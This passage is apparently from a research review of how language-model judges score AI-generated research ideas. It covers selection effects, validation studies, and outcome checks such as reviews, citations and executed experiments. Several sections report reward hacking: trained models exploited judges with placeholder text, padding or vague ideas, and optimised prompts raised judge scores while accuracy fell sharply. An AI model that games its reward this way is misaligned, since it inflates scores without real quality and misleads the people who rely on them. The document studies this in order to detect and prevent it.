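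Averaging repeated ratings from the same model doesn't remove such errors. Suppose that the 0.57 and 0.59 in the InsightPro check are both correlations with individual experts' scores. One expert's scores would then correlate with the experts' shared opinion at about 0.75, and Astra's scores would correlate with it at about 0.78. The average of five experts' scores would reach 0.93, but the average of five ratings from Astra would stay near 0.78 if its ratings barely vary between runs.

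## What changes when the score filters ideas or trains the system

Studies that validate a judge usually compare its scores with people's on an ordinary sample of good and bad ideas. A research system, however, acts only on the few ideas the judge scored highest. Overrated ideas are more likely than underrated ones to be among those few, so the judge's errors no longer balance out.

### What the highest score is worth

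Put an idea's score $S$ and its quality $Q$ on scales with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and suppose that together they follow a bell curve with correlation $r$. Then

$$Q = rS + \sqrt{1-r^2}\,\varepsilon,$$

where $\varepsilon$ averages 0 and is independent of the score. Knowing that an idea has the highest of $N$ scores gives no information about its $\varepsilon$, so that term still averages 0 and

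$$\mathbb{E}[Q_{\text{best-scored}}] = r\;\mathbb{E}\big[\max(S_1,\dots,S_N)\big].$$

The highest of 100 scores is on average about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, as in the earlier example with a correlation of 0.2. In the survey of several thousand scientists, no model judge's ratings correlated above 0.35 with the scientists' ratings. With a correlation of 0.35, the top-scoring idea is on average only 0.9 standard deviations better than a typical one.

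| Ideas scored | Average highest score | Average quality of that idea, if r = 0.35 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| 100 | 2.5 | 0.9 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 1.1 |
| 10,000 | 3.9 | 1.3 |

The same rule governs any procedure that keeps the best-scored of N candidates, including the best-of-N tests in *IdeaReward* (2026).

Filtering ideas by score can still be worthwhile. If we define an excellent idea as one whose quality is more than 2 standard deviations above the mean, about 2.3% of ideas are excellent. The highest-scoring idea out of 100 has about a 12% chance of being excellent and about an 18% chance of being worse than average. If a score costs a few cents and an experiment takes a week, that fivefold improvement is well worth having. Quality here means one scientist's noisy rating, so the improvement should be somewhat larger if measured by that scientist's settled opinion.

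The calculation assumes that the score works as well at the top of the scale as in the middle. If a judge can separate dull ideas from decent ones, but not decent ones from excellent ones, its scores can correlate well with people's ratings on a mixed sample and still make the choice among the top-scoring ideas almost random. Even if the bell curve holds throughout, the correlation within the top-scoring tenth falls from 0.35 to about 0.15, because the scores there vary little. The calculation also assumes 100 separate ideas. If a system has written 20 near-copies of each of five ideas, the choice is effectively among five, and the average highest score drops to about 1.2.

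The correlation may also be negative. *HindSight* (2026) reports a rank correlation of −0.29 between a language model's novelty ratings and a measure of how well generated ideas anticipated later research. If the formula applied there, the idea rated most novel out of 100 would score about 0.7 standard deviations below average on that measure.

Finally, $r$ must be measured on the kind of ideas that the system will score. *Old Ideas, Novel Problems* (Sternlicht, Shahid and colleagues, 2026) tested six novelty judges on human-written ideas and then on pairs that set a human idea against a generated one. The human ideas came from conference papers whose reviewers agreed about their originality, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the others from only the name of a research area. Small changes to the prompt had large effects. Telling a judge that reviewers had found one idea novel and the other not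 could change its verdict on more than half of the pairs and move its accuracy by over 50 points. In one comparison of two judges, the judge that was steadier on human ideas collapsed on generated ones.

The researchers assumed that every generated idea was less novel than the human idea paired with it. A professor checked 30 pairs, mostly ones the strongest judge had got wrong, and agreed with this assumption every time. The instability doesn't depend on the assumption, since two opposite verdicts on the same pair can't both be right.

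### Reward hacking

Selection noise explains why an idea with a score of 2.5 may have a quality of only 0.9. This noise makes a filter less useful, but the chosen ideas are still better than average as long as $r$ is positive. Reward hacking is worse. It happens when search or training finds features that raise the score without raising quality, and then produces more and more of them.

An invented judge shows why a validation study can miss the danger. Its score is

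$$J = q + 0.5\,\ell,$$

where $q$ is quality, with a standard deviation of 1, and $\ell$ is the length of the write-up in hundreds of words. In the validation sample the write-ups have nearly the same length, with a standard deviation of 20 words. The judge therefore correlates with quality at 0.995. A system trained on this score then discovers that extra words are easier to produce than better ideas, and adds 400 of them to everything it writes. The average score rises by 2 and the average quality doesn't change. A new study of the longer write-ups alone would again find a correlation of 0.995, because they are all longer by the same amount.

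The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) describes reward hacking both during training and when a finished model is in use. *FlowPIE* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a reward model to score ideas and evolves them through selection, crossover and mutation at the time of use. Such a search can exploit a judge's weakness even though no model's weights change. Similarly, AutoDiscovery's early search could be rewarded repeatedly for findings that earlier results had already implied.

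### More than fifty prompts for one judge

*Debate as Reward* (Salimi, Aghakasiri and colleagues, 2026) gives an unusually full account of reward hacking in idea generation. The researchers wanted to train a small model, Qwen 2.5 with 14 billion parameters, to answer research questions with good ideas. They took questions from accepted machine-learning papers, withheld the papers' solutions from the generator, and had a language-model judge decide whether each generated idea matched the paper's core method. They chose this test over asking the judge whether an idea was novel because they considered language models better at detecting similarity than novelty.

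For each question the model writes eight ideas, and each receives a reward of 1 or 0. Training then makes an idea more or less likely according to how far its reward lies from the group's average,

$$A_i = R_i - \frac{1}{8}\sum_{j=1}^{8} R_j.$$

If one idea in eight matches, its advantage is 7/8 and each of the others gets −1/8, so a single mistaken reward has a strong effect. The researchers used a variant of this method that corrects a known bias towards long answers.

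Training still produced outputs that exploited the judge. Some ideas became extremely long, some very specific but irrelevant, and others so vague that they could match almost anything. In the strangest exploit, the model wrote a placeholder, such as "... your answer here ...", instead of an idea. The judge had the paper's abstract in its prompt, so it filled in the missing idea, matched its own text to the abstract and gave a reward of 1. The average reward stayed near zero for six passes through the data, rose sharply, and was close to 1 by the eleventh. Taken alone, the reward curve looks like excellent progress. Salimi and colleagues discovered the cause by reading the outputs that had earned a reward.

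They tried more than fifty prompting strategies for the judge and tested the changes on 177 examples labelled by seven experts, including examples of reward hacking. Their final judge uses three copies of a larger model. Two act as analysts, breaking the idea and the abstract into technical components and debating whether the methods match. The third reads the debate and decides.

| Judge | Share of rewarded ideas that deserved it | Share of deserving ideas rewarded |
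|---|---|---|
| Similarity of text embeddings | 58% | 69% |
| One call to a model | 85% | 49% |
| Two analysts and an evaluator | 100% | 30% |

The choice makes sense for training, where a missed reward slows learning but a false one reinforces an idea that didn't deserve it. However, the 100% is based on few cases. From the published accuracy, about 55 of the 177 ideas deserved a reward, so the judge rewarded only about 17. Even if one reward in ten were normally wrong, 17 correct rewards out of 17 would not be very surprising. The researchers also chose the prompts and the debate format on these same examples, which makes the result look better than it would on new ones. The examples also contain only exploits that the model had already found, and it can find others with further training.

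The most important evidence comes from human experts, who scored anonymous ideas for 30 open questions from doctoral students. On scales from 1 to 5, the trained system's ideas averaged 3.43 for novelty and 3.38 for effectiveness, compared with 2.83 and 2.93 for the untrained model's. They scored lower on feasibility, at 3.13 compared with 3.29. The trained system wrote ten ideas per question and picked the one it considered most novel, so these differences aren't due to training alone. Still, in an automatic evaluation on one set of papers, training raised the novelty score by 0.37 and picking from ten added only 0.14. The study is good evidence that training on an imperfect reward can help once the worst loopholes have been fixed.

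### Rewards for distance from earlier papers

A system can avoid asking a judge for an opinion by measuring how far an idea lies from existing work. *Probing Scientific General Intelligence of LLMs with Scientist-Aligned Workflows* (2025) trains a small model this way while it works on the questions. A search retrieves four related papers, and a program turns the idea and the papers into vectors, lists of numbers that represent their meaning. If $\bar c$ is the average cosine similarity between the idea and the papers, the novelty reward is

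$$R_{\text{novelty}} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } 10\,(1-\bar c) > 5,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

so an idea earns the reward when its average similarity is below 0.5. A second reward checks only that the answer has the right format.

Neither reward measures whether the idea addresses the question. Suppose the question is how to predict the three-dimensional structure of RNA. A sensible improvement on existing methods might have a similarity of 0.6 to the retrieved papers and receive no reward, while a correctly formatted bread recipe might have a similarity of 0.1 and receive the full reward. More plausibly, a model could exploit the reward by describing an old method in unusual vocabulary. A poor search query can also make almost any idea look novel, because it returns papers that have little in common with the idea.

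After training, the model's average novelty score rose from 49.36 to 62.06. The paper illustrates the change with two proposals for the RNA question. The one from before training combined two standard components, and the one from after training offered a "dual-branch transformer", a "differentiable physics engine" and a module for estimating confidence. The later proposal is still on topic, so the higher score here doesn't come from changing the subject. It could be a better idea or just a more technical description, and the experiment reports no gain in feasibility or expert opinion that would settle which. The paper warns that pursuing novelty alone risks implausible ideas, and it recommends adding rewards for rigour or feasibility.

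In mathematics or programming, giving a bonus for unusual answers only if they are correct, as *ExTra* (2026) does, prevents most of this. Research ideas cannot be tested for correctness when they are written, so a second score, with its own errors, has to replace that test.

### Whether people checked the trained system's ideas

*Reinforcing Agentic Creativity in Scientific Ideation with Night Science* (Kargupta, Cucerzan and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that writes long-term research proposals and learns when to search distant literature, simulate a debate or reverse a common assumption. "Night science" is the loose, exploratory side of research, as opposed to the orderly testing of hypotheses. The system's reward is the average of three ratings by GPT-4.1: distance from earlier work, feasibility and relevance to the problem. The relevance rating would be low for off-topic text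 such as the bread recipe. For feasibility, the reward uses the weakest phase of the plan, so several easy phases can't make up for an impossible one.

The researchers then used other models to compare the proposals with reference proposals, which GPT-5.1 had reconstructed from the records of funded American projects. SciJudge, a model trained to predict citations, judged likely impact, and GPT-5.1 judged originality.

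| System | Preferred to the reference for impact | Preferred to the reference for originality |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 0.5% | 2.5% |
| GPT-4.1, untrained | 3.9% | 12.2% |
| Trained system, 8 billion parameters | 29.9% | 56.3% |

To check these judges, two experienced researchers compared proposals with their references. They agreed with SciJudge on impact in 76.7% of 60 comparisons, excluding ties. The paper reports 72.4% agreement with GPT-5.1 on originality, but the count it gives, 43 out of 60, is 71.7%. On 15 pairs that both researchers judged, they agreed with each other 80.0% of the time on impact and 86.7% on originality.

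The 60 comparisons in this check cover 33 pairs spread over all three systems in the table, only one of which was trained, and the paper gives only the pooled agreement. The automatic judges almost always preferred the reference to the untrained systems' proposals. If people did too, agreement on those easy pairs would be high even if the judges did poorly on harder ones. Suppose each system supplied 20 of the comparisons, and people agreed with SciJudge on 19 of 20 for each untrained system. The total of 46 agreements would then include only 8 of 20, or 40%, for the trained system. The same total is consistent with agreement on about 15 of 20 for every system.

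The check therefore supports the claim that the judges can recognise weak proposals, but it gives little evidence that people would also rate highly what the system learned to write. A variant with an extra reward for its intermediate steps scored even higher on originality, at 61.6%, but when the researchers read one of its proposals, they found unverifiable numerical claims about learning gains.

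### Selection and optimisation that found true hypotheses

Some evidence is more encouraging. In *Selecting LLM-Generated Hypotheses Raises Truth Beyond What an LLM Panel Expects*, which checks each claim against a table of results, selection clearly improved what a model proposed. In the main test, Claude Sonnet made claims about NAS-Bench-201, which covers small neural-network designs. Each claim states that a specific change to a network has a larger or smaller effect when another part has a specific setting. Of the 1,740 possible claims, 198 are true.

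Other language models rated how likely each claim was without seeing the results, and the researchers calibrated those ratings against the table. The score for a run of ten claims is its excess truth,

$$R = \sum_h (T_h - \pi_h),$$

where $T_h$ is 1 if claim $h$ is true and 0 if not, and $\pi_h$ is the panel's calibrated probability. A true claim to which the panel gave 30% adds 0.7, and a false one subtracts 0.3.

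In the baseline, Sonnet wrote ten claims directly. In the alternative, it drafted 30 and then kept ten in a separate call, where it was told to keep claims it considered at least 55% likely but expected other models to put below 50%. Over 24 runs of each kind, selection raised $R$ by 1.77 per run (90% interval 1.30 to 2.25), and the share of true claims rose from 79% to 83%. The researchers had registered this test in advance. They had picked the procedure as the best of 19 evaluations, in which its gain was 1.98, so its gain was only slightly smaller in the fresh runs.

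Most of the gain came from the selection step rather than the larger pool. The selected claims scored 2.87 on average, while ten random claims from the same pools would have scored 1.32, close to the 1.10 for direct generation. Selecting the claims most likely to be true removed the gain, though this comparison is less fair because $R$ is low for claims that everybody expects.

The result is narrower than the title suggests. The 240 selected claims include only 93 different ones, and a few of these contribute most of the gain. When the researchers allowed for this, the interval widened to between 0.38 and 3.30, and the gain was no longer statistically significant when measured against Sonnet's own expectations instead of the panel's. Part of the gain came from avoiding claims that narrowly missed the threshold for truth. Sonnet also doesn't seem to have followed its instructions. When questioned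 separately, it rated only 27% of the claims it had kept at 55% or higher, compared with 45% of those it had rejected. The rule helped when applied to GPT-6 Astra's claims on this benchmark, but not on another, HPOBench.

The study is some evidence that a language model can select usefully among its own hypotheses. It doesn't validate a score for interestingness or utility, because $R$ measures whether a hypothesis is true when other models did not predict it, and an unexpected fact about a small neural network may still be dull.

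The same study evolved another procedure to maximise the sum of the novelty and quality ratings given by a judge, Claude Opus. This sum can range from 2 to 20.

| Generator and benchmark | Judge's rating, direct → optimised | True claims, direct → optimised |
|---|---|---|
| Opus, NAS-Bench-201 | 8.25 → 8.88 | 87% → 28% |
| GPT, NAS-Bench-201 | 8.04 → 8.63 | 69% → 26% |
| Sonnet, HPOBench | 8.12 → 9.17 | 82% → 43% |
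| Opus, HPOBench | 8.17 → 9.96 | 90% → 42% |
| GPT, HPOBench | 8.33 → 8.63 | 89% → 35% |

The evolved instructions banned two types of claim "because experts find them obvious", but those types were the most often true. On HPOBench, the remaining claims were also less accurate than direct claims of the same type, so the ban explains only part of the loss of accuracy. This result comes from one procedure from one optimisation run, but few studies of idea judges can measure such a loss so directly.

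Training on a proxy can also produce ideas that experts prefer. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025) trained a model to write research plans for goals taken from published papers. For each goal, another model had extracted ten requirements that a good plan should meet. A frozen copy of the untrained model graded the plans using this list, which was hidden from the model writing them. In a 225-hour study, machine-learning experts preferred the trained model's plans for 70% of the goals. The experts also found these plans more useful as a reference for graduate students, which is close to rating utility for a stated purpose.

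Early in Goel and colleagues' project, the plans grew much longer, since a longer plan meets more requirements by chance and model graders tend to favor length. The team then set a strict length limit on the final plan. Their task was probably easier than scoring interestingness because the grader checked specific requirements and somebody had already decided that the goal was worth pursuing.

### Checks on optimised output

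The most direct check is to have people rate the ideas the score selected, mixed with ideas chosen at random and ideas from before the optimisation, without telling them which are which. The mixture is essential because in the invented example with the longer write-ups, the correlation stayed at 0.995 throughout, and only comparing average quality before and after training would have revealed the problem. If selection improves ratings by 0.9 standard deviations, about 20 ideas per group give an 80% chance of detecting it. Detecting half that improvement with the same probability takes about 80 per group. Researchers should also report how much the optimisation raised the score it targeted, a figure missing from AutoDiscovery's comparison of four rewards.

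A laboratory should test some ideas chosen at random, whatever their scores. If it tests 50 ideas a month and picks five of them this way, it will gradually learn how many good ideas the filter rejects, which it can't learn by testing only high-scoring ideas. If the score is useful, the five random tests will on average produce weaker results than tests of five high-scoring ideas, but they let the laboratory find out whether the score is useful.

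A judge that played no part in training can expose tricks that work on only one model. *GIANTS* (2026) uses Gemini 2.5 Flash as the judge during training and Gemini 3 Pro for the final evaluation. This protection is limited because judges share many errors, and these two come from the same model family. In the hypothesis study, GPT-6 Astra as a second judge rated the optimised claims lower for quality than the direct ones but higher for novelty, so its total hardly changed. The lower quality ratings signalled a problem but did not reveal that most of the claims were false. Where a program can verify part of the output, the share of true claims should appear beside every other score. This includes excess truth, which in two cases rose for the judge-optimised claims while the share of true ones fell sharply.

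A surprise score needs testing before anyone optimises it. The hypothesis study's first version asked the panel only how likely an effect was to be larger, and treated everything else, including "no difference", as a vote for smaller. True claims of a smaller effect could therefore never count as surprising, although they made up 57% of the true claims on NAS-Bench-201. When Opus could read the results of low-compute experiments before proposing hypotheses, its share of "larger" claims rose from 27% to 53%. That shift accounts for nearly all of an apparent gain that had passed a pre-registered test. Comparing the true claims that the score could reward with all true claims would have exposed the fault without new experiments.

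Diversity needs tracking because a system can raise its average score by repeating whatever worked. Kargupta and colleagues sort proposals into seven types of research idea and calculate

$$D = \frac{e^{H}}{7}, \qquad H = -\sum_{k=1}^{7} p_k \ln p_k,$$

where $p_k$ is the share of proposals of type $k$. An even spread gives 1, and a system that divides its proposals equally between two types gets 0.29. Training raised this figure from 0.74 to 0.94, which is evidence against a collapse into one favourite formula. The variant with the higher originality score reached only 0.85.

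Such broad types can miss a narrower change, so simpler features such as length, vocabulary and the kind of claim are worth counting too. In the hypothesis study, the evolved instructions tried to ban two types of claim that had made up nearly all of Sonnet's direct claims on NAS-Bench-201. After optimisation, the share of other types was 74%, up from 3%. A count of claim types would have shown this shift immediately, and someone could then have looked up a few of the new claims in the table.

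## Reviews, citations and experiments as independent checks

Most studies of automatic idea judges compare their scores with people's opinions, which are noisy and can change from one month to the next. Researchers can instead track what later happens to an idea, including how reviewers rate the resulting paper, whether other scientists cite it, and whether an experiment works.

| Outcome | What it measures | When it arrives | Ideas that never receive it |
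|---|---|---|---|
| Peer review | What a few reviewers think of a finished paper | Months after submission | Ideas nobody writes up and submits |
| Citations | How often later papers refer to the work | Often a year or more after publication | Ideas nobody publishes |
| Experiment | Whether a method or hypothesis passes a stated test | Minutes to months after someone starts | Ideas too vague, slow or expensive to test |

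Most generated ideas are never reviewed, cited or tested in experiments. A system can write thousands of ideas in a day, and people will turn only a few into papers, usually ones that somebody already liked. A score validated on those few may not work on the rest. Reviews and citations also measure the paper rather than the idea.

### Predicting reviews and citations from the idea alone

*IdeaReward* tries to separate the idea from the paper that presents it. Its benchmark contains 3,056 comparisons, of which 1,865 come from conference reviews, 1,091 from citations and 100 from the direct judgments of two experts. Most comparisons are between two ideas, and in the rest a judge ranks four.

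For the reviews and citations, a language model reduces each paper to a card with a title, research question, motivation, method and experimental plan. It then rewrites the card as a proposal, leaving out the results and any names the paper coined. Each review pair contains an accepted paper and a rejected one from the same conference and research area, with average review scores at least half a point apart. Each citation pair contains two papers on similar subjects from the same three months. One has at least 30 citations and has accumulated them at least twice as fast as the other.

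The researchers tested 23 existing evaluators and trained their own reward model, also called IdeaReward, on 19,670 pairs. About 44% of the pairs came from reviews of earlier papers and 28% from citations, and the researchers generated the rest automatically. The table gives the pairwise accuracy of some of the judges. SciJudge predicts citations, and DeepReviewer reviews papers.

| Judge | Reviews | Citations | Human against model ideas | Two model ideas |
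|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, prompted | 58.0% | 58.8% | 79% | 82% |
| Qwen3.8-27B, prompted | 62.8% | 57.6% | 81% | 91% |
| DeepReviewer | 58.1% | 57.4% | 52% | 79% |
| SciJudge | 51.6% | 60.6% | 20% | 52% |
| IdeaReward, Qwen version | 67.8% | 72.4% | 98% | 94% |

Among existing evaluators, Qwen3.8-27B did best on reviews and SciJudge did best on citations. The trained model, with only 8 billion parameters, beat both. It had the advantage of training on cards made in much the same way as the test cards, but from older papers. The result shows that a card contains information about how a paper will fare, and that ordinary judges miss much of it.

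Some of that information may be superficial. During the benchmark's development, a rule that picks the card mentioning more baselines (the existing methods a new one must beat) reached 57.0% on review pairs, one point below GPT-5.5. The trained model does much better than this rule, so it has learned to do more than count baselines.

#### Whether a paper's fate reflects its idea

The benchmark assumes that the better-reviewed or more-cited paper had the better idea. To check this, two AI researchers ranked the anonymous cards in 200 comparisons, half of them pairs and half sets of four. In 84.5% of cases, their first choice was the paper with the best reviews or the most citations. For pairs alone, their choice matched the reviews 88% of the time and the citations 84% of the time.

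This is remarkably high, given that two conference reviewers who have read the full papers favour the same one in only about 61% of random pairs. Part of the difference arises because the benchmark's pairs are further apart than random ones. The two researchers may also have recognised some of the papers, and it is easy to prefer an idea when you know its paper became famous. One card printed as an example describes a reinforcement-learning method with 503 citations, including the algorithm's settings and the size of its training set, and a specialist could well identify it.

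In the pilot, the researchers also asked which idea was better overall. The answers support using a paper's outcome as a rough stand-in for that preference, but the researchers did not ask which idea was more interesting or more useful.

#### Ideas that somebody has already published

A separate test used 50 ideas from papers posted between January and October 2025. Four evaluators rated the ideas' novelty, and those with web search could find anything published up to August 2026, including the original papers. An evaluator called ARIS found 48% of the originals and still rated 42% of the ideas as novel, the lowest error rate of the four. InnoEval found only 14% of the originals. Intern-Atlas, which searches a graph of papers, retrieved 80% of them but rated every idea as novel. Access to the literature evidently doesn't help if the evaluator fails to match an idea to the paper it retrieved.

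Judges trained on outcomes can make a related error. A paper's reviews and citations reflect how new its idea was when the paper appeared. If a system proposes the same idea two years later, a judge trained on those outcomes is likely to score it highly, although the idea is now worth little. A novelty check is needed to catch this error, but the test shows that current checks often won't.

#### Whether the reward model detects human authorship

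The near-perfect accuracy on human-against-model pairs may reflect only an ability to recognise human ideas. In each of these 50 pairs, one idea came from a conference submission and the other from a language model, and two experts chose the better one. Some general-purpose reward models, which tend to favour model-written text, matched the experts' choices on as few as 8% of the pairs. This suggests that the experts nearly always preferred the human idea, so a judge could score close to 100% just by identifying which idea was human.

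IdeaReward could have learned this from its training data, which included 826 pairs in which the researchers simply labelled the human idea as better and 865 more in which a language model chose between a human idea and a generated one. Prose style is probably a weak clue to which idea is human, because a language model had rewritten the human cards too. The content may be a stronger clue. In one printed pair, the human card plans to leave out part of a dataset "due to spurious correlations", a detail that people usually learn by doing the work. The model's card proposes a "Criteria Discovery Head" and a "Justification Generator".

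A test for this shortcut used 60 pairs in which the model's idea was better. The human ideas came from papers with no citations or very poor reviews, and each generated alternative was checked by hand to confirm that it was stronger. A judge that always preferred the human idea would score 0%. The two versions of IdeaReward scored 71.6% and 76.7%, so they do not rely on authorship alone.

They may still rely on it to some extent, since the Qwen version's accuracy fell from 98% to 76.7% when the human idea was the wrong answer. If it adds a fixed bonus to human ideas and the two tests are otherwise equally hard, its accuracy without the bonus would be about 92%, which is still high. But the reversed pairs may have been harder, and the tests are too small to distinguish between the two explanations.

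The test most relevant to a research system used only generated ideas. For each of 60 topics, IdeaReward and several other judges each picked the best of seven ideas, and human experts compared their picks. The experts preferred IdeaReward's pick to GPT-5.5's on 19 topics and GPT-5.5's on 11, with 30 ties. That margin could easily be chance (p = 0.20), although IdeaReward had led GPT-5.5 by 10 to 14 points on ideas taken from papers.

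### Reviews and citations reward different things

*AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (Tong, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes SciJudge, a model trained to predict a paper's impact, defined as the citations it can be expected to collect over time. The model learned by comparing titles and abstracts in 720,341 pairs of papers, each pair from the same subfield and period. The strongest version picked the more-cited paper in 82.7% of test pairs and in 83.1% of pairs from 2025, after its training data ended. Training also helped when the two papers shared a faculty author, so the model hasn't just learned which authors are famous.

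On *IdeaReward*'s cards, SciJudge scored 60.6% on citations and 51.6% on reviews, a larger gap than chance would explain. *IdeaReward* concludes that a judge trained on one kind of outcome does not transfer well to others. The rule that counts baselines supports this conclusion, because it scored 57.0% on reviews but only 44.0% on citations. Reviewers may reward a thorough experimental plan that later readers care little about.

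Tong and colleagues found that the strongest SciJudge model picked the paper with the higher review score in 88.5% of pairs. Each pair combined a paper from the best-rated tenth of conference submissions with one from the worst-rated tenth, which makes the choice much easier. If scores follow a bell curve, a judge that correlates with review scores at only 0.44 would choose correctly in about 88% of these pairs, but in about 65% of random pairs.

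The easier pairs don't explain the whole difference, since 51.6% is well below 65%. Abstracts usually include results and IdeaReward's cards leave them out, which could also explain why SciJudge was so much less accurate on citations with the cards than in its own tests. If so, some of what SciJudge learned applies to finished papers rather than ideas. Kargupta and colleagues nonetheless used it to estimate the impact of proposals that nobody had carried out.

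The evidence that training on one outcome transfers poorly is therefore mixed. It comes from judges that other teams trained on other formats, and DeepReviewer did about equally well on reviews and citations. The direct test would be to retrain IdeaReward on reviews alone and on citations alone. IdeaReward's success on both with a single score suggests that the two outcomes have something in common. But users can't tell from a single score that an idea is likely to please reviewers and then attract few citations.

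Tong and colleagues also used SciJudge as a reward to train a model that proposes follow-ups to existing papers. Three language models voted on the results and preferred the trained model's idea to the untrained model's in 81.5% of cases. The figure was 73.0% when the reward came from the same small judge before it was trained on citations. Training the judge on citations helped, but most of the improvement did not depend on it. Nobody had carried out the new ideas, so they had no citations, and the evaluation had to rely on the opinions of language models again.

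### Surprising combinations and citation impact

AutoDiscovery uses surprise as a reward partly because earlier research had linked it to citations. Shi and Evans (2023) reported such a link in *Surprising combinations of research contents and contexts are related to impact*. They analysed tens of millions of papers and patents with a model that predicts which keywords and which cited journals are likely to occur together. Works with improbable combinations were more likely to be among the most-cited 10%.

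Their measure has the same name as AutoDiscovery's but little else in common with it. It compares a combination of topics or sources with the existing literature, and it can be computed before anyone knows an experiment's result. AutoDiscovery measures how far a result moves one language model's belief in a hypothesis. A study can therefore score high on one measure and low on the other, as when a routine study of two familiar variables overturns the model's belief, or a highly unusual combination of fields produces exactly the result the model predicted.

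The finding also covers only work that people completed and published or patented. The relation could be reversed among all ideas, including those that were never pursued or published. Suppose scientists have 1,000 ordinary ideas, of which 100 would succeed, and 1,000 odd ones, of which 50 would. Reviewers accept every future success, but they are stricter with odd ideas and publish only 100 of them, compared with 500 ordinary ones. Published odd ideas then succeed more often than published ordinary ones (50% against 20%), even though odd ideas succeed less often overall (5% against 10%).

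| | Ideas | Successes | Success rate of all ideas | Published | Success rate of published ideas |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1,000 | 100 | 10% | 500 | 20% |
| Odd | 1,000 | 50 | 5% | 100 | 50% |

Someone who studied only the published papers would find that odd ideas succeed more than twice as often as ordinary ones. A system that therefore generated odd ideas would halve its success rate, because it would be drawing from all odd ideas, not just those that had passed strict reviewers. The finding is a good reason to test surprise as a reward, but it cannot show that the reward works. That would require following up surprising and unsurprising results from the same search and comparing how they fare.

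### What happened when people carried out the ideas

Three studies led by Chenglei Si at Stanford University progressed in stages from collecting opinions to running experiments. The first, *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (Si, Yang and Hashimoto, 2024), compared ideas from 49 researchers in natural language processing with ideas from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model much weaker than today's. All the ideas were for new ways of prompting language models, on seven topics such as coding and factuality. For each topic, the model wrote 4,000 short ideas, of which only about 200 were not duplicates, and then ranked them in a tournament.

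All the ideas followed the same template, and a language model rewrote them in one style. In a small test, experts who tried to tell the human ideas from the generated ones were right half the time, no better than guessing. The generated ideas were still about 30% longer.

Seventy-nine researchers then reviewed the ideas without knowing their source. On scales from 1 to 10, they rated the model's ideas 5.64 for novelty on average and the human ideas 4.84. The model's ideas also scored higher for excitement, 5.19 to 4.55, but this difference was no longer significant when the analysis counted each idea once instead of counting each review. Excitement, the rating closest to interestingness, correlated at 0.85 with the overall score and at about zero with feasibility, so reviewers seem to have given little weight to whether anyone could carry out an idea.

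The human ideas may not have been the researchers' best. Most participants came up with their idea during the ten days of the study, and on average they ranked it in about the top 43% of their past ideas.

The study also shows that a judge validated on reviews of papers can be much less accurate on ideas. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had picked the accepted paper in 71.4% of pairs of conference submissions, so Si and colleagues used it to rank the ideas. When they later tested whether it could separate the best-rated quarter of the ideas in the study from the worst-rated quarter, its accuracy was 53.3%. Human reviewers agreed with one another only 56.1% of the time on the same kind of test, so the low figure reflects noisy ratings as well as a poor judge.

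#### From ideas to papers

In *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025), 43 researchers each spent about 100 hours carrying out one of these ideas. After they chose their preferred topics, the team randomly assigned each of them an idea; 19 of the ideas came from people and 24 from the model. The researchers could change details of the experiment but not the proposed method. Each wrote a short paper, and 58 reviewers rated the papers without knowing where the ideas came from.

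| Average rating (1–10) | Human ideas, before → after | Model ideas, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 → 4.90 | 5.78 → 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 → 4.48 | 5.65 → 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 → 4.78 | 6.00 → 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 → 3.97 | 5.38 → 3.41 |

All four ratings fell significantly more for the model's ideas than for the human ideas. The model's ideas ended up rated below the human ideas, but that final difference is not significant when each idea counts once. The study is therefore good evidence that the first reviewers overrated the model's ideas relative to the human ones, but only weak evidence that the human ideas were better.

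Chance explains only a little of the nearly 1.8-point fall in excitement. The 24 model ideas had initially scored 0.2 to 0.5 points higher for excitement than the model's ideas in the first study did on average, and unusually high scores tend to drop when new people rate the same thing. Practical compromises also contributed. One idea had excited its first reviewers because it promised an evaluation by native speakers of several languages. The researcher who carried it out replaced them with a language model to save time and money, and a reviewer then criticised the substitution. Researchers made this kind of change to six of the model's ideas, but leaving those ideas out hardly affects the results.

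The drop in novelty ratings is harder to explain, because an experiment can't make an idea less new. The finished papers may have made it easier to see how similar the methods were to existing ones, or disappointing results may have lowered reviewers' opinion of everything else. If the second explanation is right, ratings given after execution are a poor measure of novelty. The same may be true for interestingness, since a fascinating question can have a dull answer.

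The early ratings were also poor predictors of which ideas would do well. Excitement ratings before and after execution correlated at −0.32 for the model's ideas and 0.21 for the human ideas. With so few ideas, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.1 for the model's ideas and from −0.3 to 0.6 for the human ideas. Noise in the ratings would also hide even a strong relation. If the early ratings had a reliability of 0.3 and the later ones 0.6, a perfect correlation between the underlying opinions would appear as about 0.42.

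Larger studies of this kind would be expensive. The average participant earned about $2,660 for one idea, at $20 an hour plus a $600 bonus, and computing and reviews cost extra. Some ideas still received no outcome, including one the team had to abandon because it was too vague to carry out without inventing the method.

### Experiments as feedback

The third study, *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (Si, Yang and colleagues, 2026), replaced the human researchers with a program. A language model turns each idea into changes to existing code, a computer cluster runs the experiment, and the measured result becomes the idea's score. The study used two problems, which were to train a small language model to a given quality as fast as possible and to improve the mathematical reasoning of a model with 1.5 billion parameters.

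They then let language models search for better ideas over ten rounds. In each round, a model received the results of earlier ideas, combined successful ideas and proposed some completely different ones.

| | Accuracy in mathematics | Training time |
|---|---|---|
| Starting method | 48.0% | 35.9 minutes |
| Best idea from the search | 69.4% | 19.7 minutes |
| Best human solution | 68.8% | 2.1 minutes |

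The feedback clearly helped, because in a comparison with GPT-5 on the training-speed problem, the search beat independent attempts with the same number of ideas from the first round of feedback onward. On the mathematics problem, the search's narrow lead over the best student in a Stanford course could be luck, because its score is the best of about 500 ideas tested on the same questions, but its 21-point gain over the starting method is far too large to be luck.

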